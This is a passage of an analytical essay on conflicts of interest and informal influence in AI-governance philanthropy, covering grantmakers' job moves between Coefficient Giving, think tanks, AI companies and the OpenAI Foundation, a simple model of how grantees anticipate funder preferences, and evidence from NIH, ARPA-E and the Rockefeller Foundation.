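Coefficient's grantmakers differ more in government experience. Only Williams is known to have held a government job, compared with 37% of the surveyed officers. Coefficient has gained some of this experience by hiring advisers. Zachary Atran worked for Congressman Ted Lieu, Melanie Harris spent more than seven years in the US government, and Pavan Chima was a British diplomat for over a decade before joining Amazon. Advisers can tell a grantmaker how officials are likely to react to a proposal, but the grantmaker chooses whether to ask and whether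 to follow the advice.

### From the funder to think tanks and an AI company

Helen Toner left Open Philanthropy and later became director of strategy at CSET, a Georgetown think tank. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the money to launch CSET, which might not have existed otherwise. A wiki profile, *Helen Toner*, lists her as CSET's interim executive director.

It is unclear whether she had any part in the founding grant before she left, which matters more than her taking the job. A grantmaker who helps plan an institute may be the best person to help run it, and active grantmaking makes such moves more likely. But if they already hope to work there, the foundation needs somebody else to judge whether the institute is worth the money.

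Ajeya Cotra led Coefficient's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and contributed to the strategy for its AI giving in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, where she studies how advanced AI could escape human control. It is unclear whether METR has received money from Coefficient. If METR applies for a grant, she will know a good deal about how Coefficient chooses priorities, which most other applicants have to guess.

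Koji Flynn-Do took a less direct route. He consulted on nuclear weapons policy for Longview Philanthropy and studied how to divide philanthropic money for Founders Pledge, an adviser to donors. He later co-founded the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, and is now chief of staff for US policy at LawAI, a legal research group, according to LawAI's *Koji Flynn-Do*. Because his work for Longview wasn't about AI, he probably brought more understanding of donors than knowledge of AI grants to his later jobs.

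Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that confusion about his role was a problem because he had once overseen it. "Philanthropy comes with particular power dynamics that I'd like to move away from", he wrote. He also wanted his role in funding decisions to be clearer, especially because he is married to Anthropic's president.

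The separation was incomplete because Karnofsky stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He pointed out that his job at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants, but as a director of the funder he still had some authority over the people who decided on them. He disclosed the board seat in the same post.

One reader replied that the conflict was more alarming if Karnofsky was now going to influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it, such as selling shares.

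Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to give up all her shares and that this was her decision. He said the shares also carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was run. He added that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, even if she owned no shares in it. He had said earlier that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, which was not legally binding, and had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares.

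His last reason is only partly convincing. Selling the shares would not have made him impartial, but it would have reduced how much the couple stood to lose from strict regulation, and readers could reasonably care about that amount. Any Anthropic shares she has kept are probably worth far more since the company listed.

Karnofsky also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he argued for would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. This is easy to believe of a pause but less obvious for safety standards, which could cost a small competitor more than they cost Anthropic. Deborah Raji had a similar worry about licences.

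Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*, another wiki entry. By 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* no longer listed him as a board member. In about two years he moved from the field's largest funder to a think tank, and then to a company that the funder's grantees might want to restrain. There is no evidence that he expected the job while he was at Carnegie, and his marriage was already a stronger tie to Anthropic than a possible job would have been.

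A family member's job can also create these ties. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, disclosed in a footnote to his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that his wife works for MATS, the training programme that Coefficient funds. A rule about grantmakers' own job changes would not cover his wife's job.

### The OpenAI Foundation's recruits

Lennart Heim, who studies AI policy, moved from groups funded by Open Philanthropy to a different funder. He was a researcher at RAND, a professor at its graduate school and an adjunct fellow at GovAI, according to GovAI's *Lennart Heim*. He is now Director of AI Resources at the OpenAI Foundation, where his team works out how to give grantees access to AI models and computing power. He may bring a good understanding of what small research groups can use.

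Heim was hiring at least two program officers in 2026, at salaries of $220,000 to $300,000. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, they will help with grant investigations, and one will manage the relationship with OpenAI, the company. For a governance researcher, this is a well-paid job that depends on working smoothly with a company they may now be criticising. A researcher who wants it has a reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI, though there is no sign that this affected Heim's own work.

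Paul Christiano joined OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He then went to the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he worked on testing advanced models. He was still a senior technical adviser there when he joined the board. The foundation said that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

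The second part of that promise is sensibly broad, because a harsh evaluation of a competitor's model could help OpenAI. But it also keeps him from some of the work he knew best. Recusal applies only to future decisions, so he still knows anything confidential he may have learned about OpenAI's competitors through earlier tests. Christiano is a director rather than a grantmaker, but the foundation's program officers take their recommendations to the board.

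The foundation has also hired directly from Coefficient. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient, became the foundation's head of life sciences in March 2026, according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). His field is not AI governance, but the foundation could easily hire AI governance grantmakers from Coefficient too, since few other funders have people with experience of making large AI grants.

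The foundation chose Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, for AI Resilience, the programme closest to governance. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, took over its work with nonprofits and civil society. If the foundation had hired Coefficient's AI grantmakers instead, groups that Coefficient rejected might have faced the same opinions again. Zaremba may judge them differently, but a group that wants tighter rules for OpenAI would need the support of one of the company's founders to get its grant.

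Samantha Wright's move to Coefficient from the Waverley Street Foundation in June 2026 raises fewer of these problems. She previously funded climate communications and now funds AI communications, so she can bring methods from another field and is less likely to have existing loyalties to the groups applying to her. She also has more to learn about which of those groups do good work.

### Revolving doors and cooling-off periods

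People who move between government agencies and the industries those agencies regulate are often said to go through a "revolving door". Critics fear that a regulator who hopes for a well-paid industry job will go easy on a future employer, or that a former executive will bring the industry's opinions into government. Christiano's career fits this description because he joined the board of a foundation that controls an AI company while holding a government job.

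The comparison also fits grantmaking in some ways. Like a former official, a former grantmaker knows how their old employer makes decisions and can call friends who still work there. Competing groups without such contacts are at a disadvantage, even if nobody breaks a rule. Many grantmakers may also look for another job at some point. In Buteau and colleagues' survey, only 48% of program officers planned to stay in philanthropy for the rest of their careers, while 38% did not know.

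A foundation and its grantee are supposed to share a goal, unlike a regulator and the companies it regulates. If a grantmaker joins a group because it does excellent work towards that goal, the move may serve the foundation's purpose. A foundation also gives away private money and has no legal power to compel anyone, so the public has a weaker claim to control its hiring than to control a regulator's. The public still has an interest in whether policy research is independent.

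A researcher who depends on a foundation's grant may also want a job at the foundation. Fear of losing the grant and hope of being hired then both encourage the researcher to agree with the funder. The usual complaint about government concerns the reverse situation, in which officials want jobs at the companies they have power over.

Governments try to limit the problem with cooling-off periods, in which people must wait before taking certain jobs or dealing with a former employer. Senior US officials generally cannot lobby their old department for a year after leaving. Some officials who help award a contract worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from the contractor for a year. The contract rule is closer to grantmaking because it covers someone who has just given a large sum to a possible employer.

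OpenAI has adopted something similar for outsiders who inspect its work. Its November 2026 protocols for four groups of embedded assessors, including METR, include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Coefficient did not mention a waiting period when it announced Watney's appointment, but it may have an internal policy on this, and other foundations may have such rules.

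If Coefficient imposed a broad waiting period, barring departing grantmakers from joining any grantee for a year, many would have to leave AI governance because Coefficient funds so much of the field. A narrower rule would be less disruptive. Watney could leave decisions about IFP to others for a year or more and still judge every other think tank. A grantmaker who begins talks about a job with one group could tell the foundation and hand that group's grants to a colleague.

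### Few other places to look

Defenders of these moves can reply that a small field has few other sources of expertise. Coefficient Giving typically expects program officers who work on AI companies' safety policies to have at least three years of experience in AI safety and governance. Most people with that experience got it at an AI company, a government body or a nonprofit, and Coefficient funds many of the nonprofits. So one might expect roughly six out of 12 to be former grantee staff and fellows even without favouritism. Recruiting only outsiders would reduce the conflicts, but it could also leave decisions on hundreds of millions of dollars to people who cannot tell good technical research from bad.

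This is a good argument for hiring people from grantees, especially for technical subjects. It is weaker for jobs in communications or policy, for which Coefficient has found people from climate philanthropy, Congress and the British civil service. It also does not justify letting a new employee decide on grants to a former employer.

The field's small size is also partly a result of earlier funding. Four of the 12 grantmakers had spent time at GovAI, so the funder helped pay for a place that trained some of its future staff. They may have learned a lot there, but repeatedly hiring from one group raises the risk that people across the field make the same mistakes.

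## The argument that closeness passes on priorities without conditions

Grantmakers who advise a group, design its projects, sit on its board or used to work there spend a lot of time talking to its staff. Critics worry that this contact changes what the group studies, even when the grant agreement leaves it free to study anything. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Grantmakers have views about which questions matter most.
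2. Grantees learn these views through contact with grantmakers.
3. Grantees have reason to act on these views.
4. So grantees' research agendas move towards the funder's, even when no grant condition says so.

### Support and objections for each premise

Grantmakers have views about which work deserves money, since judging that is their job. Open Philanthropy designed its process to give those views influence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that it put major weight on individual leaders and program officers when choosing strategies, causes and grants. He had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk, and he called this change a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on that work.

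But a funder's staff may disagree with each other. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view of how dangerous advanced AI is, and that even the staff who worked on AI often disagreed about which grants were good enough. If each grantee moved towards its own program officer's views, the grantees' agendas might drift in different directions. Still, staff who disagree about individual grants can agree on which subjects are acceptable. Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risks, whichever officer read the application.

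Grantees do learn about these views from grantmakers. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* (Levine, 2018) set out Open Philanthropy's internal guidance, which encouraged program officers to tell groups how the funder would decide on their grants, including any preferences about how the groups should do their work. Yet a group can learn a lot without meeting anyone. The three researchers with the data-centre study could find out from a public call that Coefficient pays for work on catastrophic risks. Talking to their program officer would add detail, such as whether the officer is more excited by inspecting buildings or by tracking chips. It could also mislead them, because they might take a passing remark for a settled opinion.

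The best evidence that grantees act on what they hear also comes from the funder. According to Levine, when staff told a grantee that some activity might be good, the grantee would occasionally submit a major proposal for it or change its plans to do more of it. Some did this even though they thought the activity was a bad idea, had good reasons for thinking so, and knew more about it than the funder did. Open Philanthropy had little to gain by admitting this, so it is probably true, though "occasionally" could mean one grantee in five or one in a hundred.

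Grantees can also sometimes refuse safely, as Simply Secure found among Luminate's grantees. After some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees commonly criticised leading AI companies in public, Muehlhauser gave examples. He later withdrew two people from the list because Open Philanthropy had never supported the publication they wrote for. The remaining examples show that grantees will criticise AI companies, but not whether they will criticise their funder. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with people who criticised them, but guessed that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

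Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A group may have a reason to please its funder but a stronger reason to do what it thinks best, or it may keep its old project under a new title. The agenda may also move towards something the funder does not want. In Levine's example, the grantee moved towards what it wrongly thought the funder wanted, when the funder's staff would have preferred it to use its own judgement.

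### Four explanations of the same agreement

Suppose a survey of a funder's 15 grantees finds that 12 share the funder's view X (say, that tracking chips matters more than inspecting buildings) and three hold the opposite view, Y. Four different histories could have produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the funder changed its grantees' minds. The numbers below are invented.

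The funder may have chosen groups that already agreed with it, which is a selection effect. Suppose 20 groups that hold view X and 20 that hold view Y apply for grants. The funder accepts 60% of the X groups, which makes 12, and 15% of the Y groups, which makes three. Now 12 of its 15 grantees, or 80%, hold X, although only half of the applicants did and no group has changed its view.

Selection does not require closeness, because a funder could produce this result just by reading applications. Nor does it require a preference for X, since the groups that hold X may have written better proposals. Selection can still change the field. The funder has turned down 17 groups that hold Y and eight that hold X, and if none of the rejected groups finds money elsewhere, 80% of the surviving groups will hold X.

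Shared background can produce the same figure even if the funder favours neither side. Suppose 32 of the 40 applicants already held X, and the funder accepts 37.5% of the groups on each side. It would again have 12 grantees that hold X and three that hold Y. That many applicants might hold X because they read the same books, went to the same conferences or trained at the same institute as the grantmakers. Muehlhauser says he has believed since 2010, about five years before he joined Open Philanthropy, that superintelligence would probably be disastrous under anything like current conditions. A researcher who came across the same arguments at the time could agree with him today without either having influenced the other through a grant.

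In the other two histories, grantees actually change their views after the grant. Suppose the funder starts with eight grantees that hold X and seven that hold Y. A program officer shows four of the seven new evidence that data-centre operators can easily move chips out of a building before an inspection. These four groups change their minds, which brings the total for X to 12. Good reasons persuaded them, and they would have responded the same way to an equally expert person with no money to give.

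The four groups might also switch to X while still believing Y, because they anticipate that the funder is more likely to renew a project on chips. A count of projects would again show 12 groups working on X, but four of them would be acting against their own judgement.

A funder influences its grantees informally when it persuades them or when they anticipate what it wants. But they may also agree because the funder chose groups that already shared its views, or because they share a background. Agreement alone therefore does not support the argument about closeness. Its supporters have to show that some grantees changed their priorities after contact with the funder. If they want to blame the money, they also have to show that reasons alone would not have changed those priorities.

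### How a small hint can reverse a choice

A simple rule shows how little it takes for anticipation to matter. A group picks project A over project B if

v(A) + p(A)R > v(B) + p(B)R

Here v is a project's value to the group's mission, p is the chance of renewal the group expects if it does that project, and R is the value of the renewal, in the same units as v. Let A be the chip study and B the inspection study, and suppose, again with invented numbers, that v(A) = 8, v(B) = 10 and R = 50. If the group thinks its chance of renewal is the same either way, it picks the inspection study, which it values two units more.

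The group switches to chips if p(A) − p(B) is greater than (10 − 8) / 50 = 0.04, or four percentage points. For example, if the group expects a 65% chance of renewal with chips and 60% with inspections, chips score 8 + 0.65 × 50 = 40.5 and inspections score 10 + 0.60 × 50 = 40. A program officer could easily create this five-point gap by sounding a little more interested in one project than the other over lunch.

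The group can behave like this without being greedy, because R is the good it expects to do with the next grant. Giving up two units now for a better chance of 50 later may be what its mission requires. The group may also be wrong about p. If the officer would have renewed the inspection study just as readily, the group gained nothing by giving up the better project.

The result depends heavily on R. If another funder would replace most of the lost money, R might be only 10, and the gap would have to exceed 20 points before the group switched. Adding funders could therefore protect a group's independence more than teaching program officers to be tactful. The difference in value between the projects also matters. If the chip study were worth only 3, the gap would have to exceed 14 points even with R at 50. Anticipation is most likely to decide close choices, which are also the hardest for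 an outsider to notice.

Anticipating what a funder might support can also lead people to start good work. *Challenges of Passive Funding* (Karnofsky, 2013) describes a professor who had long wanted to propose a new group for meta-research, the study of how to improve research, but had not written the proposal because he knew of no funder likely to want it. He offered to write it after reading a post on the subject by Karnofsky's team. Dario Amodei, then an academic, told Karnofsky that a funder's possible interest had spurred him to develop a strategy and follow it through. The interest was preliminary and came with no promise of money, but it helped create Vannevar, a group of scientists who wanted to make research more efficient.

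The professor already valued his project, and the funder's interest gave him a realistic chance of paying for it. That is a good result, unlike the data-centre case, where the group abandoned its own ranking because of a hint. Amodei's case is less clear, because the funder's interest also helped shape his own. Open Philanthropy later generalised from such experiences, writing that the interest it showed in a cause was a major factor in the opportunities it could find there.

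Groups also anticipate refusals. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy. A critic argued that this discouraged founders from working with the political right. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently helped such work find money from other donors, and that the real shortage was of promising projects. Both could be right, because if founders expect a refusal and never apply, the funder will see few promising projects and may conclude that few people want to run them.

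### Which kinds of agreement are objectionable

Philosophers who write about donors often consider more than whether the money does good. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, interviewed in Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), also judges philanthropy by the relationships it creates. One relationship that worries philosophers is domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where the word described a slave's dependence on a master's will.

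Blunt (2022), in *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination*, applies this idea to a donor. He argues that domination requires four conditions: a social relationship or institution, a difference in power between the two sides, a difference large enough to make the weaker side dependent, and arbitrary power. Power is arbitrary if its use rests on the stronger side's judgement or if the weaker side cannot contest the terms. A relationship that meets these conditions is domination even if the stronger side has good intentions, achieves good results or never uses its power. Blunt imagines a kind and honest benefactor who offers to make you far richer if you become their slave, and promises that you may do as you like. He suspects that you would refuse.

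Some of Blunt's conditions fit a small group that gets most of its money from one funder, although a program officer is not a slave-owner and Blunt is concerned with very poor people whose health may depend on a foundation. The group and the funder have a relationship, the funder has more power, and renewal usually depends on the judgement of the funder's staff. It is less clear that the group is dependent. Researchers can usually find other jobs, and nobody has a right to a grant, so one could say that a refusal only puts the group back where it started. This is true of a first application but less so of a renewal, because by then the group has hired people and planned its work around the money. A group with three funders of similar size is much less dependent, even if all three are equally controlling.

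Anticipation is the most objectionable of the four explanations because it is a response to this dependence. IEET's *Freedom*, an introduction to Pettit's work, uses the example of a prisoner who changes his preferences to match the warden's. The prisoner may now get what he wants, but he is no freer. Pettit makes a similar argument about ingratiation. Someone who is left alone because he has won a powerful person's favour still depends on keeping it. A chief executive who protects an unpopular project by staying friends with the program officer is in a milder version of that position.

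Anticipation also harms people outside the group. It misleads readers, who assume that the researchers chose the question they thought most important. It also harms the funder, which in the numerical example pays for a project worth 8 when the group could have done one worth 10. Anticipation may therefore produce worse results, especially if the grantee knows its subject better than the funder does. That would be a problem even for someone who thinks results matter more than independence, a view Blunt accepts as plausible for somebody who cares only about how efficiently help arrives.

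Persuasion is not objectionable if the group is convinced by the reasons and can hear the other side, but it is more troubling when a grantmaker tries to bypass the group's judgement. In Blunt's summary, Saunders-Hastings calls an intervention paternalistic if it aims to restrict, manipulate or circumvent someone's choices because the person intervening expects to choose better. A grantmaker who explains why chips matter leaves the choice to the researchers, while one who hints that renewal depends on chips, believing the researchers would otherwise choose badly, comes much closer to paternalism.

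Saunders-Hastings does not think donors must avoid all paternalism. *Private virtues, public vices*, an exchange about her book, quotes her view that they have reason "to avoid and to minimize paternalism in their giving". One contributor adds that a donor who sincerely and openly acts on a view of what makes a good education may not be insulting anyone. By the same reasoning, a funder that says it pays only for work on catastrophic risks is not manipulating its applicants, as long as they can apply to other funders.

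Selection does little wrong to the groups that get grants, since they keep their own opinions. The objection concerns its effect on the public. Saunders-Hastings, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Doing Good and Doing Well*, finds it "presumptively objectionable" for the very rich to control matters of common concern. *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that people affected by philanthropic decisions should have some influence over them. This is hard to apply to AI governance, which could affect nearly everyone, but a funder could at least ask outsiders with different views to review its choices. Selection would matter much less if several funders of similar size disagreed. The problem is that one funder supplies most of the money, and keeping program officers at a distance from grantees would not change that.

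If a funder and its grantees agree because of a shared background, nobody has done anything wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If 12 groups hold a view because their founders all read the same three books, an official who hears from all 12 learns little more than she could have learned from the books.

### When grantees influence the grantmaker

Priorities also pass from researchers to funders. Karnofsky describes one case at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he met people who were worried about advanced AI and found their ideas interesting but doubtful. In 2012 he published his reasons for being sceptical of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the problem. He had assumed that experts in computing had strong arguments against its views but were not bothering to make them.

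Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks without having any concrete reason to dismiss them. The reception of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, changed his view the most. It got much more favourable attention than he had expected, and he found the published criticisms weak. A conference in early 2015 helped to convince him that the risk was real.

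Karnofsky called his changing social circle a factor in his change of views, but "a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and passed on other people's views to him. Karnofsky's explanation is detailed and believable, but people can't easily tell how much their friends have influenced them, since an argument often sounds better from somebody they like. Whatever the cause, he came to share views that some of Open Philanthropy's later grantees had held for years. An observer who saw only the agreement might wrongly conclude that the grantees had adopted the funder's priorities.

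Some critics think that such ties bias grants. Some of them have a stake in the matter because the main funders turned down their own groups. They argue that many AI safety grantmakers are former researchers and few are former campaigners, so they find research proposals easier to appreciate, and that friendly relations with researchers could subtly affect their decisions. If this is right, political advocacy groups suffer because they lack friends at the funder, and closeness has passed researchers' priorities on to grantmakers.

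Open Philanthropy admitted part of this in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", or accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. It wrote that its program officers were sometimes friends with many of the best advisers and grantees, and that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it". Staff were supposed to tell decision-makers about such ties, look for opposing arguments, study the main issues themselves, ask how a relationship might be distorting their opinion, and consult colleagues without such ties.

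The essay still opposed excluding friends. In its example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. If a few projects like the second do most of the good a funder achieves, ignoring the people who are best at spotting them could mean missing much of that good. But friendship can also make a mediocre project look like a future success. A funder that expects most of its grants to fail will also take a long time to notice that its friends' projects fail more often than others.

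Grantees often start these relationships. Levine wrote that people would ask Open Philanthropy's staff to brainstorm or join their boards, insisting that they wanted only ideas, when often they really wanted money. Staff joked that too many people had heard the saying that if you want money, you should ask for advice. An invitation to advise a group can therefore be part of its fundraising, and a grantmaker who has helped shape a plan may find it harder to refuse to fund the plan.

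### The case for closeness

The first benefit of closeness is better information. Grantees know more than grantmakers about their own work, but they have reason to hide bad news. According to Levine, Open Philanthropy by default received little criticism and worried that it was making mistakes people did not want to mention. It responded mainly by building strong, trusting relationships with leaders in each field. It also encouraged program officers to admit their own faults, to ask grantees what they would complain about at the water cooler, and to seek out blunt people and people too powerful to care about the funder's opinion. An anonymous survey can collect some of the same criticism, but it makes it hard to ask critics what they meant.

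Closeness also lets grantees and funders correct mistakes faster, including grantees' wrong guesses about what the funder wants. The researchers who are about to drop their inspection study because of a remark at lunch could ask the program officer whether continuing it would hurt their chances of renewal. Levine suggested that officers say when a remark is only a passing thought and tell the grantee that they would defer to its judgement. If the researchers believe this, p(A) and p(B) become equal, and they go back to the project they think is better. They are more likely to believe an officer who has accepted a refusal before.

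If funders kept their distance, groups would still try to guess what they wanted, and might guess badly from old grants and job notices. Karnofsky's early attempts at passive funding showed how hard it is for a funder to have no effect on what groups propose. When his team asked large charities for their best unfunded projects, some offered long lists of vague possibilities and asked which ones interested the funder most. Every detailed proposal he had seen from a large organisation had been written for a specific funder. Companies get money from investors but eventually have to satisfy customers, whereas nonprofits depend on funders both to start a project and to decide whether it succeeded.

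The third benefit is coordination, since a grantmaker can warn groups about duplicate studies and point out gaps. GiveWell concluded in 2015 that a funder should be active where it can offer something others cannot, and a broad view of a field is probably the best example. But coordination can easily reduce variety. If chips and inspections are both plausible approaches, a field with one group working on each will learn more than a field where a well-informed grantmaker has moved both groups to chips.

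These benefits do not all require the same kind of closeness. The researchers need to trust the officer enough to report a failure and ask an awkward question, which may take a few honest conversations a year. They do not need to live with the officer or have the officer on their board. The case for frank, regular contact is therefore strong, but the case for friendship and formal power is weaker, because these add new loyalties and may not add much information.

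### Observations that would separate the explanations

To tell the four explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what groups thought before they first dealt with the funder, and what they would do if their funding no longer depended on their choice. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the agreement.

| Explanation | Before first contact | If the funder guarantees renewal for any project | If the funder leaves the field |
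|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Accepted groups mostly agree with the funder, and rejected groups mostly do not | Grantees keep their agenda | Grantees keep their view |
| Shared background | Accepted and rejected groups agree with the funder about equally often | Grantees keep their agenda | Grantees keep their view |
| Persuasion | Many future grantees disagree with the funder | Grantees keep their new agenda | Grantees keep their new view |
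| Anticipation | Many future grantees disagree with the funder | Grantees return to the projects they prefer | Grantees return to those projects or adapt to the next funder |

Rejected applications are needed to separate selection from shared background, but usually only the funder has a full set of them. Old publications are a partial substitute, since they show what a group's founders were writing before they asked for money. If researchers published an idea in 2012 and the funder adopted it in 2015, the funder did not give them the idea and may have got it from them.

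Separating persuasion from anticipation is harder, because both begin after contact and lead to the same projects. Funders rarely guarantee renewal, but a large unrestricted gift from someone else has a similar effect, because it lowers R. If a group goes back to inspections soon after receiving such a gift, it was probably anticipating. Researchers could also rank their possible projects in an anonymous survey, as if each were certain to be funded, and the rankings could be compared with their current work. Timing helps too, because anticipation should produce more changes in the months before a renewal, while persuasion can happen whenever new evidence appears.

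A change of program officer would also help distinguish anticipation from persuasion. Suppose the new officer prefers inspections and has published no new arguments for them. If several grantees move from chips to inspections within a few months, anticipation is the more likely explanation. If they stay with chips and can explain why, the previous officer probably persuaded them, or they had preferred chips all along.

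Some groups will fit two rows of the table. The researchers might switch to chips to get the grant, then come to believe after three years of work that chips are more important. They will keep studying chips when the grant ends, so it will look as if the funder persuaded them to switch. Only something they wrote at the time of the switch, such as an email or board minutes, could show that they still thought inspections were the better project.

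## Evidence that involved grantmakers change what is studied

Funding clearly affects what researchers study, but it is harder to show that a grantmaker's involvement has a separate effect. A group that takes up chip tracking after receiving a large new grant for it might have done so without ever meeting anyone at the foundation. The best studies of this question come from medicine, energy and biology, where funders have kept records for much longer than in AI governance.

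### What money does without a relationship

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lets scientists propose almost any topic that fits its broad aims. It also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for topics the agency has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much it costs to get scientists to change what they study.

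The data covered 453 requests from 2006 to 2009. An algorithm compared the text of each request with what each scientist had already published. It scored two documents as similar if both often used terms that are rare elsewhere. Myers then modelled which scientists applied, accounting for the money on offer and the number of likely competitors.

Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have had to offer about four times as much money to get a scientist to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million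 a year.

One standard deviation is a small change. Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, a difference most outsiders would hardly notice.

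Changing research direction is difficult, partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and specialised knowledge is hard to replace. It may also hurt a scientist's career. Undark (2025) describes an analysis of about 30 million papers and patents from 1970 to 2020, which found that scientists who moved outside their field fared worse.

Myers's study isolates the effect of money fairly well, because a scientist could read a request and apply without knowing anyone at the NIH. The agency's staff did help choose the topics, and they told Myers that they often used requests to fill gaps in their portfolio. Congress also pressed for work on particular diseases. But the requests resemble a foundation's public list of wanted projects more than advice from a program officer, and the study does not measure personal contact.

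If a small change of topic costs $1 million a year, a program officer's remark over lunch seems unlikely to cause one. This weakens the argument about closeness, but it may not apply to AI governance. The three researchers with the data-centre study have no laboratory to re-equip, so they could switch to chips much more cheaply than a virologist could switch viruses. NIH applicants could also ignore a request and propose their own topic to the same agency. Myers measured whether scientists would apply for new money, while a governance group near the end of its grant may be trying to save its staff's jobs.

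### Officers who overrule the reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, gives its program directors unusual freedom. Each director, a technical expert on a three-year term, designs a programme around a technical problem, invites proposals, and recommends which to fund. The agency's head makes the formal decision but nearly always follows the recommendation. Outside experts also score every proposal, so researchers can compare the directors' choices with what ordinary peer review would have funded.

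Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, made this comparison with 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. They also interviewed nine current and former staff. For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average review score and counted down from the top to the number the programme had funded, then drew a line there. One battery programme funded nine of its 74 proposals, so the line fell below the ninth-highest score. Any funded proposal below the line was chosen because of the director's judgement.

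Of the 165 completed projects in the study, worth $393 million, 55% had scored below the cutoff. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%. The directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent, but choosing projects by score alone would have changed about half of the portfolio.

A proposal's chance of selection rose by 19 percentage points with each extra point in its average reviewer score, on a five-point scale. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to prefer those on which the reviewers disagreed. One enthusiastic reviewer seemed to help a proposal, while a single very low score did little harm. Directors were also more likely to fund a proposal that reviewers called "creative" than others with the same average score.

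The projects that directors rescued from low scores did about as well as the rest on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. The two exceptions, among 15 comparisons, were that projects with an especially low minimum score were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe the proposals that directors passed over despite high scores, so nobody knows whether those would have done better. Kearney disclosed working as an investor at a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

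This is the best evidence that an individual grantmaker matters apart from the money, because the comparison keeps the size of each programme fixed and changes only who chooses what to fund. But it shows only that the directors changed which ideas received money, not whether any researcher took up a new idea to please a director. ARPA-E also weakens the claim that strong officers make a field uniform. Its staff said they tried to fund several approaches to the same problem, and its battery programme paid for new materials, new manufacturing methods and batteries without lithium.

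ARPA-E's program directors change the milestones, budgets and timelines of projects already under way, according to the National Academies' assessment of the agency. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that staff modified projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Among the 165 completed projects in the later study, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

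Projects that ARPA-E staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without cuts. Staff may have been good at spotting failing projects, or the cuts may have caused some of the failures. ARPA-E made these changes through the formal terms of its awards. When a foundation officer persuades a group over the phone to study something else, the influence is informal and leaves much less data.

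### Warren Weaver and the new biology

In an older case, the Rockefeller Foundation's staff set out to change biology. Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, used the foundation's archives to trace the work of Warren Weaver, a physicist who took charge of its natural sciences division in 1932. Weaver wanted biologists to use the methods of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology" for the result.

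Before Weaver, the Rockefeller philanthropies did little to direct research. They spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, almost all on buildings and endowments at a few leading institutions. The trustees feared that choosing individual projects would look like dictating the course of science. By the late 1920s, however, American universities had outgrown the foundation's resources, and it could keep its influence only by concentrating on fewer subjects.

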